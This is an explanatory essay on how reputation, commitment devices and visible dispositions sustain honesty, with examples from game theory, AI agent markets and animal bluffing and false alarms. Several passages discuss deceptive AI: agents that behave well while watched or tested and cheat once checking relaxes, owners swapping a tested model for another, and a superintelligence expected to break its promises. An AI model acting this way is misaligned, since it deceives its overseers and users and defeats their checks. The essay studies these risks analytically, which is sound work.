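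Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the idea to relationships without a known end. They proved that if there is some chance that an agent is the honest kind, a patient agent earns nearly as much, in every equilibrium, as it would if it could publicly bind itself to honesty. This deals with the problem of customers who expect the worst. Suppose customers initially see a 1 per cent chance that the agent is the honest kind. A customer who refuses to trust it must think honest work less than 57 per cent likely, so seeing honest work multiplies that 1 per cent by more than 7/4. After this has happened at most eight times, the probability is above 57 per cent and customers trust the agent, and a patient agent loses little by waiting that long.

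The argument works only if customers can see how the agent behaves even when they do not trust it. An agent that nobody hires produces no record, so it may need a free trial or a public test before its reputation can grow.

### Reputation among strangers

Many customers will use a particular agent only once, so its reward for honesty has to come from others who hear of its record, which is called indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a population of 100 players who met in random pairs. One player in each pair could give up an amount c of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit b. Helping raised a player's public score by one and refusing lowered it by one. Each player helped only those whose score met its own minimum. More successful players left more offspring. In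 one run, with c at a tenth of b, every player had the same rule after 166 generations, which was to help anyone whose score was not negative. Players averaged only 2.5 meetings per generation, so they almost never met the same partner twice.

Cooperation requires that the chance q of knowing a partner's record be greater than c/b, where c is what a helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. In a population that refuses help only to players with a known bad record, a helper gives up c and receives b, for a net gain of b − c. A player who never helps receives b only when its partner does not know its record, so it gains (1 − q)b on average. Helping is better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

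In the delegation game, an honest agent earns 4 from every customer, while an agent that has cheated earns 6 from each customer who has not heard about it and nothing from the rest. If a fraction q of customers have heard, the honest agent earns more when 4 > 6(1 − q), which requires q to be more than a third. This threshold is the extra profit from cheating a customer, 2, divided by the full profit from cheating one, 6.

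Cooperation did not last forever in Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, which allowed new strategies to appear. Once nearly everyone helped, players gained no advantage from checking reputations, and those who helped everyone became more common by chance. Players who never helped then exploited them and spread, until players who checked reputations recovered.

Nowak and Sigmund's later review, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005), describes a further difficulty. Refusing to help a cheat also lowers one's own score, so every scoring rule that both sustains cooperation and is evolutionarily stable distinguishes justified refusals from unjustified ones. But applying such a rule requires information about the partner's earlier partners, and about their partners in turn. Cooperation can also break down when players disagree about who has behaved well, and gossip can spread false rumours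 as well as true reports.

Experiments with people support the basic mechanism. Many participants more than doubled their donations when they knew others would hear about it. But some gave even when nobody would find out, which a selfish concern for reputation cannot explain.

### When a cheat can change its name

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating could not start again under another name, but on the internet it often can. An AI agent's owner may find this especially easy, since the same software can run under any number of names. If a new name is free and customers treat newcomers well, a firm loses nothing by ruining its reputation, and the honesty threshold no longer holds for any d.

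*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet at random. With permanent names, everyone cooperates. When members can change names at will, cooperation survives if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a record. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name then has to accept that treatment again.

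The dues fall on honest newcomers too, which is wasteful, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. One alternative is to trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then distrust all newcomers for a while. But in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be trusted. In their model, a person loses only about half the value of one fully cooperative meeting over their whole time in the community.

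In the delegation game, the dues have to be larger if cheats are hard to catch. An agent that cheats gains 2 now, but with probability p it is caught and has to pay K at the next deal, so K has to be at least 2 / (dp). With d at 0.9, that is 2.2 if customers always catch a cheat and 22 if they catch one in ten. An honest newcomer expects to earn 40 over its lifetime, so it would still enter the market if the dues were 22, even though they would take more than half of its earnings. Other honest newcomers with less money or patience might stay out.

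A fixed entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest users. They prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and then certifies a name it cannot see, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Users remain anonymous but cannot shed a bad record. Those who decline the identifier arouse suspicion, so in equilibrium everyone accepts it. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, because an owner allowed one per copy could get more by making more copies.

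### Why reputations fade

Even with permanent names, a seller's reputation can fade if customers see only imperfect evidence of what it did. Cripps and colleagues give the example of a seller who would earn 2 per period if it could commit to high effort. Suppose customers get a good result 90 per cent of the time after high effort and 10 per cent of the time after low effort. If they know that the seller cares only about its payoff, the seller can average at most 1.875, because customers sometimes have to punish it for bad results that are only bad luck. If there is a small chance that the seller is the honest kind, a patient seller averages nearly 2, by Fudenberg and Levine's result, but Cripps and colleagues proved that this advantage is temporary.

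A long record makes each new result less important. Suppose customers are 99 per cent sure that a seller is the honest kind. They expect complaints about 5 per cent of an honest seller's deals and 15 per cent of an ordinary seller's. A single complaint lowers their confidence only to 97 per cent, so an ordinary seller can cut corners on a deal and lose very little trust. It will be tempted to do so repeatedly, and over several hundred deals the extra complaints will show customers that it isn't the honest kind.

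An ordinary seller can't hide its type forever by never cutting corners. If customers expected perfect conduct from ordinary and honest sellers alike, they would blame every complaint on bad luck, and the ordinary seller would have no reason to behave well. So an ordinary seller must sometimes cheat, and customers almost certainly learn its type in the end. Under perfect monitoring, where customers see every lapse, a reputation can last forever because the first lapse would give the seller away. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) later extended the result that reputations disappear to customers who keep their impressions private.

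Customers who know that a seller is ordinary can still leave when results are bad, and the fear of losing them can keep the seller partly honest even in a long relationship, as in the threshold calculation. But these customers no longer have the additional trust that comes from believing the seller might be honest by nature.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a seller's reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about what kind of seller they face. A change of owner or staff could do this. Replacing the model behind an AI agent every few months might have the same effect, because customers can't be sure that each new version is as honest as the last. But the agent's past record is then a weaker guide to the new version's honesty, so the developer has to keep earning customers' confidence.

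### Trust as a decision to stop checking

Most of these models assume that evidence about past conduct takes no effort to gather. In practice, someone has to read the contract an agent drafted or test the code it wrote, and customers who trust an agent skip some of that work. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trusting a partner as monitoring it less. Observers can measure this kind of trust without knowing what goes on inside a person or a machine.

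Perret and colleagues simulated pairs of players who met for about 50 rounds and gave up some of their payoff each time they checked whether a partner had cooperated. Some players always cooperated, others never did, and some checked every round and copied the partner's last move. A trusting player checked every round until the partner had built up a lead of three cooperative moves, then checked only one round in four. If it caught the partner cheating, it went back to checking every round. The simulation also included an exploiter, which cooperated until its partner began checking less often and then cheated.

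In games with a strong temptation to cheat, trusting players were the most common type when checking costs were moderate. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies raised cooperation at every checking cost the researchers tested. Players who always checked lost too much of their payoff to checking, and those who never checked were easy to exploit. Trust also helped when players occasionally cheated by accident, because a partner who wasn't checking didn't retaliate. When players had little reason to cheat a cooperative partner, trust made little difference unless they made such mistakes.

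The best amount of checking depended on how strong the temptation to cheat was. When trusting players checked one round in 25 instead of one in four, cooperation rose in the games with weaker temptation but fell in the one with the strongest, probably because exploiters could cheat more often before being caught. By the model's formula, an exploiter in a 50-round game can expect to cheat about four times before a partner who checks one round in four catches it, and about 21 times if the partner checks one round in 25. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once oversight relaxes.

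### Users and developers of AI

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this definition of trust to the market for AI. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones. Some users always adopt a system and never check it, some never adopt, and others check the system they use and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Successful strategies spread among users and among developers.

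Suppose a user's adoption is worth 4 per round to a developer, safety costs 1, each relationship lasts ten rounds, and there are no fines. A user who checks will adopt an unsafe system in the first round and then leave, so the developer earns 4 once, an average of 0.4 per round.

| Users | Safe developer earns per round | Unsafe developer earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt and never check | 3 | 4 |
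| Check and leave if the system is unsafe | 3 | 0.4 |
| Never adopt | −1 | 0 |

If a share x of adopters never check, an unsafe developer's average payoff is 4x + 0.4(1 − x), which exceeds the safe developer's 3 once x is above 72 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent of users protect everyone else, but each of them would save money by not checking while developers are behaving well. As more users stop checking, the market moves towards the point where unsafe developers do better than safe ones.

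Fines move that point. In the same example, a fine of 0.5 per round raises the critical share from 72 to 84 per cent. A fine of 1, equal to the cost of safety, raises it to 100 per cent, and anything larger makes safety the better choice even if nobody checks. Bashir and colleagues found three simple long-run outcomes, each stable under different conditions:

- **Nobody adopts AI, and developers make it unsafe.** This is stable if unsafe AI leaves its users worse off than no AI.
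- **Everyone adopts unsafe AI.** This is stable if unsafe AI is still better for users than none, and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety.
- **Everyone adopts safe AI.** This is stable if the fine is larger than the cost of safety.

If unsafe AI harms its users and fines are high, there are two stable outcomes, one in which all users refuse AI and one in which all adopt safe AI. Checking then influences which outcome a market reaches. It cannot replace the fine in the long run, because when users check and all developers are safe, users who stop checking do better than those who continue, which makes that market unstable.

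In simulations with a fine well below the cost of safety, the outcome depended heavily on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, developers quickly became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, compared with the 4 that a safe system was worth to its user, the market cycled between safe and unsafe development. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. In a second set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. Safe development then survived higher checking costs, because some users kept trying strategies that involved checking, but it still collapsed at a cost of 2 under the main settings.

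Users in the model learn only from their own checks, whereas real users also read reviews and news reports, so the model probably understates the force of reputation. Two other simplifications probably bias it the other way, in favour of safe developers. The model imposes a fine for every unsafe system that users adopt, even if nobody has noticed the problem, and its developers are either always safe or always unsafe, so none can behave well until users relax and then become unsafe.

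If such a developer is added to the example, occasional checks deter it only if they are frequent enough. Suppose it is safe for three rounds and cuts safety as soon as users begin to trust it. If users still check one round in four, it averages about 2.3 per round, less than the 3 it would earn by staying safe. If they check only one round in 20, it averages about 3.3, so it does better by cutting safety.

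## Commitment theory: when being unable to cheat pays

A developer that is free to cut safety may hold back for fear of losing business, but only while users keep checking and more deals lie ahead. A commitment instead removes the option to cheat, or sets up a penalty in advance that makes cheating unattractive. It can therefore work even in a single deal with a stranger, where a reputation has no value.

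The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic example in 1960, and Robert Frank, also an economist, retells it in *Passions within Reason* (1988). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, but both know that the victim will have no reason to keep this promise once free, so the kidnapper reluctantly decides to kill the victim. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can reveal it if the victim ever talks. The victim then has a reason to stay silent, so the kidnapper can believe the promise and let the victim live.

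In the delegation game, a stranger would hire an agent only if they could see that it was unable to cheat, and that agent would earn 4. If the restriction were hidden, the stranger would not hire the agent, just as they would not hire one that was free to cheat.

### A conscience that others can see

Frank proposed that emotions can commit people to a course of action, as blackmail does in Schelling's example. Suppose Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase, and taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he won't sue, so Smith can safely steal the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to sue anyway, he won't steal it, and Jones keeps the briefcase without losing any earnings.

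Guilt can support promises as anger supports threats. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), Frank observed that a blush may embarrass a liar, but that being known as a blusher is a great advantage in deals that require trust. He defined an honest person as someone who doesn't cheat a partner even when nobody could punish it. Such a person passes up some easy money but attracts partners, provided they can recognise the disposition. Schelling and others had already suggested that irrational dispositions might benefit the people who have them, but Frank pointed out that none of them had addressed how others would notice such a disposition.

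In Frank's main example, two people enter a joint venture in which either can cheat without being punished.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest person gets | 4 | 0 |
| Cheat gets | 6 | 2 |

Cheating earns 2 more than honesty, whatever the partner does. But anyone can spend 1 to inspect a possible partner and learn whether that person is honest or a cheat. Honest people who inspect deal only with each other and keep 3 after the cost of inspection. Cheats have to deal with other cheats and get 2, so honesty spreads.

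Inspection becomes less worthwhile as cheats become rarer. If a share h of the population is honest, an honest person who accepts any partner expects 4h, which exceeds the 3 from inspecting once h is above 75 per cent. Honest people then stop inspecting. A cheat now expects 6h + 2(1 − h), or about 5, and cheats spread until inspection is worthwhile again. The population settles at 75 per cent honest, with some honest people inspecting and others accepting any partner. Both types then average 3, which a cheat achieves by finding an honest partner one time in four.

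If inspection costs c, the honest share of the population settles at 1 − c/4, which is 90 per cent at a cost of 0.4 and 99 per cent at 0.04. Above a cost of 2, honest people who inspect earn less than cheats do from each other, and honesty dies out. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's model, also draws the general conclusion that a society will have more cheats when it costs more to judge character.

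### Whether cheats can fake the signs

Frank's model leaves out cheats who look honest. Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but not the kindness would take help and give none. Koliofotis (2021) acknowledges in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* that such cheats would drive honesty to extinction in Frank's model, and that Frank assumed there were none.

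Koliofotis thinks the argument in Frank's book still holds, because there a single emotion causes both the conduct and the sign. Sympathy makes people treat others fairly, and it also shows in their faces. A mutation that stopped the fair treatment would do so by weakening sympathy, which would also change the face. One objection is that the brain might control conduct and expression separately, so evolution could remove one and leave the other. Koliofotis replies that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the two probably share parts. This shows how honest signs could last, but experiments are needed to test whether any human emotion works this way.

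The evidence about people is mixed. In a review of Frank's book, Collins (2012) doubts that emotions are hard to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, discuss experiments in which people who had talked face to face predicted better than chance whether their partner would cooperate. But even with this ability, cooperative players earned less than selfish ones. This matters because Frank restated in his reply (2005) his own rule that a theory may credit people with unselfish tastes only if it can plausibly show that those tastes don't hold them back in competition.

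*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory amounts to the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization" and inherits its serious problems. In Gauthier's account, rational people adopt a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy. A familiar problem is that a person still gains more by cheating once a partner has read their intentions and agreed to the deal. Anyone who can reconsider at that point has not given up the option of cheating. Frank's argument therefore works only if people cannot switch off their conscience.

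### How much others need to see

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a mathematical way to study such dispositions that separates what players want from what makes them spread. In the delegation game, for example, an agent might feel guilt worth 3 when it cheats. Cheating then feels worth 3 instead of 6, so the agent works honestly for 4. But the guilt isn't subtracted from its earnings, and only earnings determine how many successors it has. Güth and Yaari found that a taste for reciprocity could spread even though acting on it sometimes reduces a player's earnings, because opponents who could see the taste treated that player differently.

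Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, then varied how often players could see each other's preferences. When they always could, only efficient outcomes were stable, meaning that no other outcome was better for every player. When they never could, each player in a stable outcome earned as much as possible given what the other did, which rules out honesty in a single deal like Frank's. These results mostly held when visibility was nearly perfect or nearly absent, but even a tiny chance of seeing preferences could destabilise some bad outcomes.

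In the delegation game, even a little visibility can help honest agents. Suppose customers see an agent's true disposition with probability v, and otherwise know only what share of agents are honest. When honest agents are rare, customers hire only agents they can see are honest. Honest agents then earn 4v and cheats earn nothing, so honesty spreads however small v is. Once more than 57 per cent of agents are honest, customers also hire agents whose disposition they can't see. Honest agents then take over only if v is above a third, the same threshold as for the share of customers who had to know an agent's past. If v is lower, the population settles at 57 per cent honest. But a visible disposition, unlike a good record, can help an agent that has no past.

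Visibility is less helpful if customers sometimes mistake a cheat for an honest agent. Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of honest agents and 10 per cent of cheats. If only 1 per cent of agents are honest, an agent that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being honest, far below the 57 per cent that customers require. Customers hire nobody, so honesty brings no reward. Honest agents have to make up about 13 per cent of the population before passing the test wins them any work. From there they spread to about 92 per cent, at which point customers begin to hire even agents that fail. A fairly good test can therefore keep a market mostly honest, but it can't make a market honest if too few agents are honest to begin with.

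### Programs that read each other

Computer programs could in principle be completely visible to each other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the source code of the other player's program and then acts. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains, two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

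*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and cheats everyone else. In Frank's joint venture, two CliqueBots get 4 each. A player who switches to any other program is cheated and gets at most 2, so neither player gains by switching, even though they meet only once. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce the same range of outcomes as endless repetition. That range includes bad outcomes, since two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium.

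CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in a friendly program's code makes CliqueBot treat it as an enemy. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore designed FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. It states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", the system can prove the claim itself. Let the claim be that both FairBots cooperate. If that were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem the claim is then provable, so both cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them in different languages.

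Another version simulates its opponent and copies what the simulated opponent does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which eventually ends the chain. If ε is 5 per cent, a program that always cheats earns an average of 2.2 against this version, while a cooperative program earns 4.

Even when two agents can fully see how each other works, their behaviour can be hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) found that some designs cooperate under these conditions when one would expect them to cheat each other. It also found designs that nobody can exploit and that give others a reason to make themselves readable.

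For AI agents built on neural networks, the larger obstacle is that the source code reveals very little about how they will behave. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. What the agent does depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet work out from them how it would behave in every situation. CliqueBot's check for an exact copy would still work on a file of weights, but two identical models can behave differently if their owners give them different instructions. Simulation works too, but only for the situations somebody thinks to simulate. A proof would have to cover everything the agent might meet in the outside world, and would need a precise definition of honest conduct.

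### Would a capable AI keep a promise?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss a much more powerful kind of agent in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a deal in which people let a young AI that doesn't care about them grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to devote a good share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the deal.

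Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no sense of honour and no practical reason to keep its promises. People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution gave people a general dislike of cheating because it could not easily produce people who were honest only when their reputation was at stake. They doubt that AI training would produce the same dislike. They also argue that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. They compare it to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once those peoples could no longer resist.

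A young AI might have good reason to bind itself to keep its word, for instance if a rival AI threatened both it and humanity, and it might even succeed. But people could not distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to a used-car buyer who cannot tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, the problem Akerlof described. They think the most realistic AI would keep its word to partners who could tell in advance whether it would, and cheat everyone else.

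Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Frank that honesty is an advantage when partners can recognise it, and they cite FairBot as evidence that superintelligences could trust one another. But they disagree with him about what a conscience is for, and see honesty beyond what a good reputation requires as a side effect of how evolution works. In Frank's theory, that extra honesty attracts partners, because people would refuse to deal with someone they knew kept promises only when it suited them. If he is right, customers who could tell which AI agents are unconditionally honest would prefer them, and developers would have a reason to train for that trait deliberately.

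Frank's argument also requires the trait to last. A person can't decide to stop feeling guilty, but an AI might modify itself or be succeeded by a different version. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. They expect any trained taste for keeping promises to turn into something strange and unhelpful in a superintelligence. A conscience that did survive would keep an AI honest even in its last deal, when reputation no longer matters. The main dispute is therefore whether it would survive, and both sides argue largely by analogy with human evolution.

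Their conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. An agent that needs customers is in a very different position from a superintelligence that doesn't depend on anyone.

### Are AI agents easier to read than people?

AI agents are in some ways easier to inspect than people. A tester can copy an agent and put it in the same situation a thousand times, varying one detail at a time, while a person would remember the earlier attempts. Researchers can also examine what happens inside the network as it works. And the result of testing one copy applies to every identical copy, so customers can share the cost. If 25 customers split an inspection that costs 1, each pays 0.04, and the honest share in Frank's example rises from 75 to 99 per cent.

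An AI agent's outward signs of honesty, however, are less informative than a human blush. Koliofotis's defence of Frank depends on the same emotion producing both honest conduct and its visible sign. Developers can train an agent to sound candid without training it to act honestly, so its manner may be closer to a false green beard, which displays the sign of a trait without the trait itself. A capable agent may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

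An owner can also change an agent after the inspection, by giving it new instructions or replacing the model. If this is easy, owners who plan to cheat can submit an honest version for testing and deploy another. Every agent then passes, and customers can't tell the honest ones from the deceptive ones, as in the anonymous pool. To prevent this, an outside firm could run the agent and publish a digital fingerprint of its weights and instructions, which would change if the owner altered either. Customers could compare it with the fingerprint of the tested agent to confirm that they were getting the same one, but they still wouldn't know how it would behave in situations the test left out.

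Customers may not need to read the network if ordinary software around it limits what it can do. For example, a payment system can refuse transfers above a set amount. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and release money on a public blockchain, can also read each other's code. The agent's owner could place a deposit in one and lose it if an inspector finds cheating. Like the dues that newcomers pay, the deposit has to be larger if cheats are hard to catch.

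## Field studies of animals: how often signals are false

Theory explains how honest and false signals can coexist, but not how common the false ones are. Field biologists have counted false signals in several species. To do so, they need to know something the deceived animals don't, such as how hard a crab can grip or whether a snake is nearby.

### Bluffing in fights

Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that live in cavities and fight over them with blows that can break a crab's shell. To threaten a rival, a mantis shrimp raises its head and spreads its front limbs. Just after moulting, its new skeleton is still soft, and it would probably die in a fight. The biologists Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell noticed that newly moulted animals threaten rivals anyway. According to the University of Rochester, Eldridge Adams then watched hundreds of confrontations and found that the strongest and weakest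 animals make threats, and that threats are most common just after a moult. Opponents often retreat because they cannot tell a bluff from a real threat. These observations show that bluffing works, but they don't show what share of all threats are bluffs.

Biologists have better figures for fiddler crabs. A male has one enormous claw, which he waves at females and uses to fight other males. If he loses it, he grows another of about the same length, but lighter and thinner. Biologists can recognise a regrown claw by its thin finger and missing teeth, but other crabs apparently cannot. For *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success* (2008), Reaney, Milner and colleagues caught the males in 25 randomly placed one-metre squares near Darwin, Australia. Of the 269 males, 20 (7.4 per cent) had regrown claws. The share was 3.9 per cent among small males and 10.7 per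 cent among large ones, perhaps because larger crabs had lived longer and had more chances to lose a claw.

Other populations contain more bluffers. Muramatsu and Koga's *Fighting with an unreliable weapon* reports regrown claws on 29 of 139 males (21 per cent) filmed fighting in Japan. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that the share reached 44 per cent in another species.

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008) confirmed in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits* that regrown claws exaggerate a male crab's strength. They had 86 crabs pinch a force sensor, and regrown claws closed less forcefully than original claws of the same size. Males with longer regrown claws still tended to be stronger, but mostly because they had bigger bodies.

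Bluffing with a regrown claw hurts a crab more when he is defending a burrow than when he is trying to take one. Owners with original claws won 92 of 98 fights against challengers with original claws and 38 of 44 against challengers with regrown ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But owners with regrown claws won only 24 of 34. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest that a wandering male can choose an opponent he is likely to beat, while an owner has to face any challenger.

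Reaney and colleagues found that other males were no more likely to challenge owners with regrown claws than owners with original claws, but in 20 of 27 matched pairs the bluffer gave up his burrow first. None of the 33 males seen mating had a regrown claw. The researchers suggest that females reject the poorer burrows that bluffers end up with. However, if bluffers mated as often as other males, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none among 33, so this is weak evidence that bluffing reduces their chances of mating.

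In Japan, bluffers (males with regrown claws) won 42 per cent of their fights against males with original claws. They tended to pick smaller opponents and to give up when a fight escalated. Males with original claws often persisted against rivals with longer claws, and won 43 per cent of these fights when the longer claw was regrown. Because males can't tell which claws are regrown, those with large original claws presumably have to fight more often than they would if nobody bluffed.

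Song sparrows seem to make more reliable threats. William Searcy and colleagues played recorded song in a male's territory, noted how he responded, and then showed him a stuffed sparrow that he could attack. The amount of quiet "soft song" predicted which males would attack, but their other displays did not. However, Számadó cites later studies in which some aggressive males consistently threatened less than expected and some less aggressive males threatened more.

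A sparrow that bluffs at close range risks an attack, and it may meet the same rival again. Neighbouring males often become less hostile once they settle their boundaries, according to *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* The risk of attack and the chance of meeting again both favour honesty in the models discussed earlier, but the sparrow experiments did not test whether they explain the sparrows' honesty.

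### False alarms over food

An animal that hears an alarm call usually can't wait to see whether the predator is real, so callers can use false alarms to frighten competitors away from food. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, describes an experiment by Anders Møller in which great tits gave false alarms at feeding sites. The birds did this when they could not easily drive away some of the competitors present, and more often when the food was concentrated in one place. False alarms can outnumber true ones in such studies, and other birds still respond. They usually dive for cover, according to *Selective selfishness in alarm calling behaviour*.

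Wheeler himself studied a group of wild capuchin monkeys in Argentina. He hung platforms of banana pieces from trees and followed individual monkeys for 499 observation periods, 45 hours in all. When capuchins see a wild cat or a snake, they give a rapid series of calls known as hiccups. Wheeler classed such a series as deceptive only if it met several conditions:

- There was no predator nearby, nor anything a monkey might mistake for one.
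- The caller did not flee, threaten anything or suddenly stare at the ground.
- No other monkey had given an alarm in the previous minute.
- The caller was not under attack from another monkey.

Wheeler classed 25 of the monkeys' 60 urgent series of calls as deceptive. Of the rest, 4 were responses to possible threats, 15 followed other monkeys' alarms, and 16 came from monkeys under attack.

The pattern of the 25 calls supports his reading. Low-ranking monkeys, which could not take the bananas by force, gave 24 of the calls. In 20 cases the caller was within two metres of a platform with food, while about 11 would be expected from where the callers spent their time. The calls were also more common when the food was on fewer platforms, which high-ranking monkeys could guard more easily.

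Wheeler could not tell whether the monkeys meant to deceive. They may have learned that calling leads to food, or they may just call when stressed. Either way, the calls are functionally deceptive if callers benefit from the mistaken response. But only 10 of the 25 calls made another monkey flee, and the caller probably got more food in 7 of those 10 cases.

*Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) applied Wheeler's approach to a much larger sample in China. The researchers filmed 200 feeding sessions with ten cameras and analysed 7,772 calls. They classed 3,915 calls (50 per cent) as deceptive and only 221 as responses to possible threats. The rate of deceptive calls was highest in winter, when natural food is scarce. However, the monkeys make the same sound in response to many kinds of disturbance, and the researchers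 acknowledge that it may be a general alert or a sign of distress. If so, many of the calls they classed as deceptive were not false warnings of a predator.

### How many false alarms should a listener tolerate?

Suppose that ignoring a true alarm costs an animal 20, because it may be killed, while fleeing from a false one costs 1, because it loses some food. Let t be the share of alarms that are true. Ignoring alarms costs 20t on average, and fleeing costs 1 − t. Fleeing is therefore better when 20t > 1 − t, which requires t to be more than 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The animal should flee even if 19 alarms in 20 are false. In general, responding pays if:

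t > cost of believing a false signal / (cost of believing a false signal + cost of ignoring a true one)

| Cost of ignoring a true signal | Cost of believing a false one | Share that must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |

The first row describes the customer in the delegation game, who can tolerate far fewer lies than a bird listening for hawks. But some buyers of AI services are more like the bird. If an AI agent sells fraud warnings that take a minute to check, and a missed fraud costs thousands, a company may sensibly keep using the agent even if it exaggerates most threats.

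Listeners can often respond to an alarm in a way that loses them less than fleeing, such as looking around. Suppose looking around loses the animal 0.1 and halves its loss from a real predator, from 20 to 10. Looking is then better than doing nothing if more than about 1 per cent of alarms are true, and fleeing is better than looking if more than about 8 per cent are. Between those two rates, the animal should look up but stay with its food.

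Capuchins behave somewhat like this. Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, recorded how monkeys responded to alarms for which he could find no cause. They fled after 27 per cent of 44 such alarms away from contested food, but after only 8 per cent of 105 at the banana platforms. The share after which they only looked around was similar in both settings, at 25 and 22 per cent.

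The sound of the call does not seem to explain the difference. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, found that true and false alarms were almost identical acoustically. When they played recordings away from contested food, capuchins reacted to false alarms as often as to true ones. So the monkeys appear to take account of where they hear a call. The reason is less clear. They may expect false alarms near food, or they may ignore all sorts of signals while competing for it.

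Siberian jays also consider who is calling. They live in small groups that defend a territory, and neighbours sometimes sneak in and give false hawk alarms to get food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, report that observers saw deceptive calls about every fifth day but a perched hawk only about once every 8.5 months. That is about 52 false alarms for each hawk. If a neighbour gave one true alarm per hawk, about 2 per cent of neighbours' alarms would be true, and fleeing from them would be worthwhile only if ignoring a real alarm did at least 52 times as much harm as fleeing from a false one.

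Cunha and Griesser played recorded hawk alarms to breeding jays that were feeding alone. In one experiment, 12 birds left after an average of 0.3 seconds when the caller was a former member of their group, and after 9 seconds when it was a stranger. In a second experiment, the birds took 20 seconds to leave after a neighbour's alarm and 15 after a stranger's, a difference that could be due to chance. Without any alarm they stayed for 45 seconds. Jays meet their neighbours about once a day, so familiarity alone does not make them trust a caller. Trust seems to come from having lived in the same group, where the birds depended on each other's survival.

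Neighbours may still gain from lying because the jays are not always so sceptical. In an earlier experiment, breeders that were feeding with young birds all fled immediately when they heard strangers' alarms. Cunha and Griesser suggest that the breeders fled because young jays learn from watching them.

### Deception between species

The same calculation applies when the deceiver belongs to another species. In southern Africa, birds called fork-tailed drongos give true alarms when they see predators, but also false ones that scare other animals into dropping food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* notes that pied babblers defend themselves better by listening to drongos, although they lose some food to false alarms. The drongos' victims would lose more if they ignored the alarms altogether.

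The drongos' victims can, however, stop responding to a particular call if they hear it too often. Tom Flower and colleagues reported in 2014 that drongos get around this by imitating the alarms of many species and often switching to a different one after a failed attempt. A victim that learns to distrust one call may still respond to the next. This undermines a simple reputation system in which the listener tracks how reliable each call has been. Tracking the caller would be harder to evade, but a babbler that distrusted every drongo alarm would also lose the true warnings.

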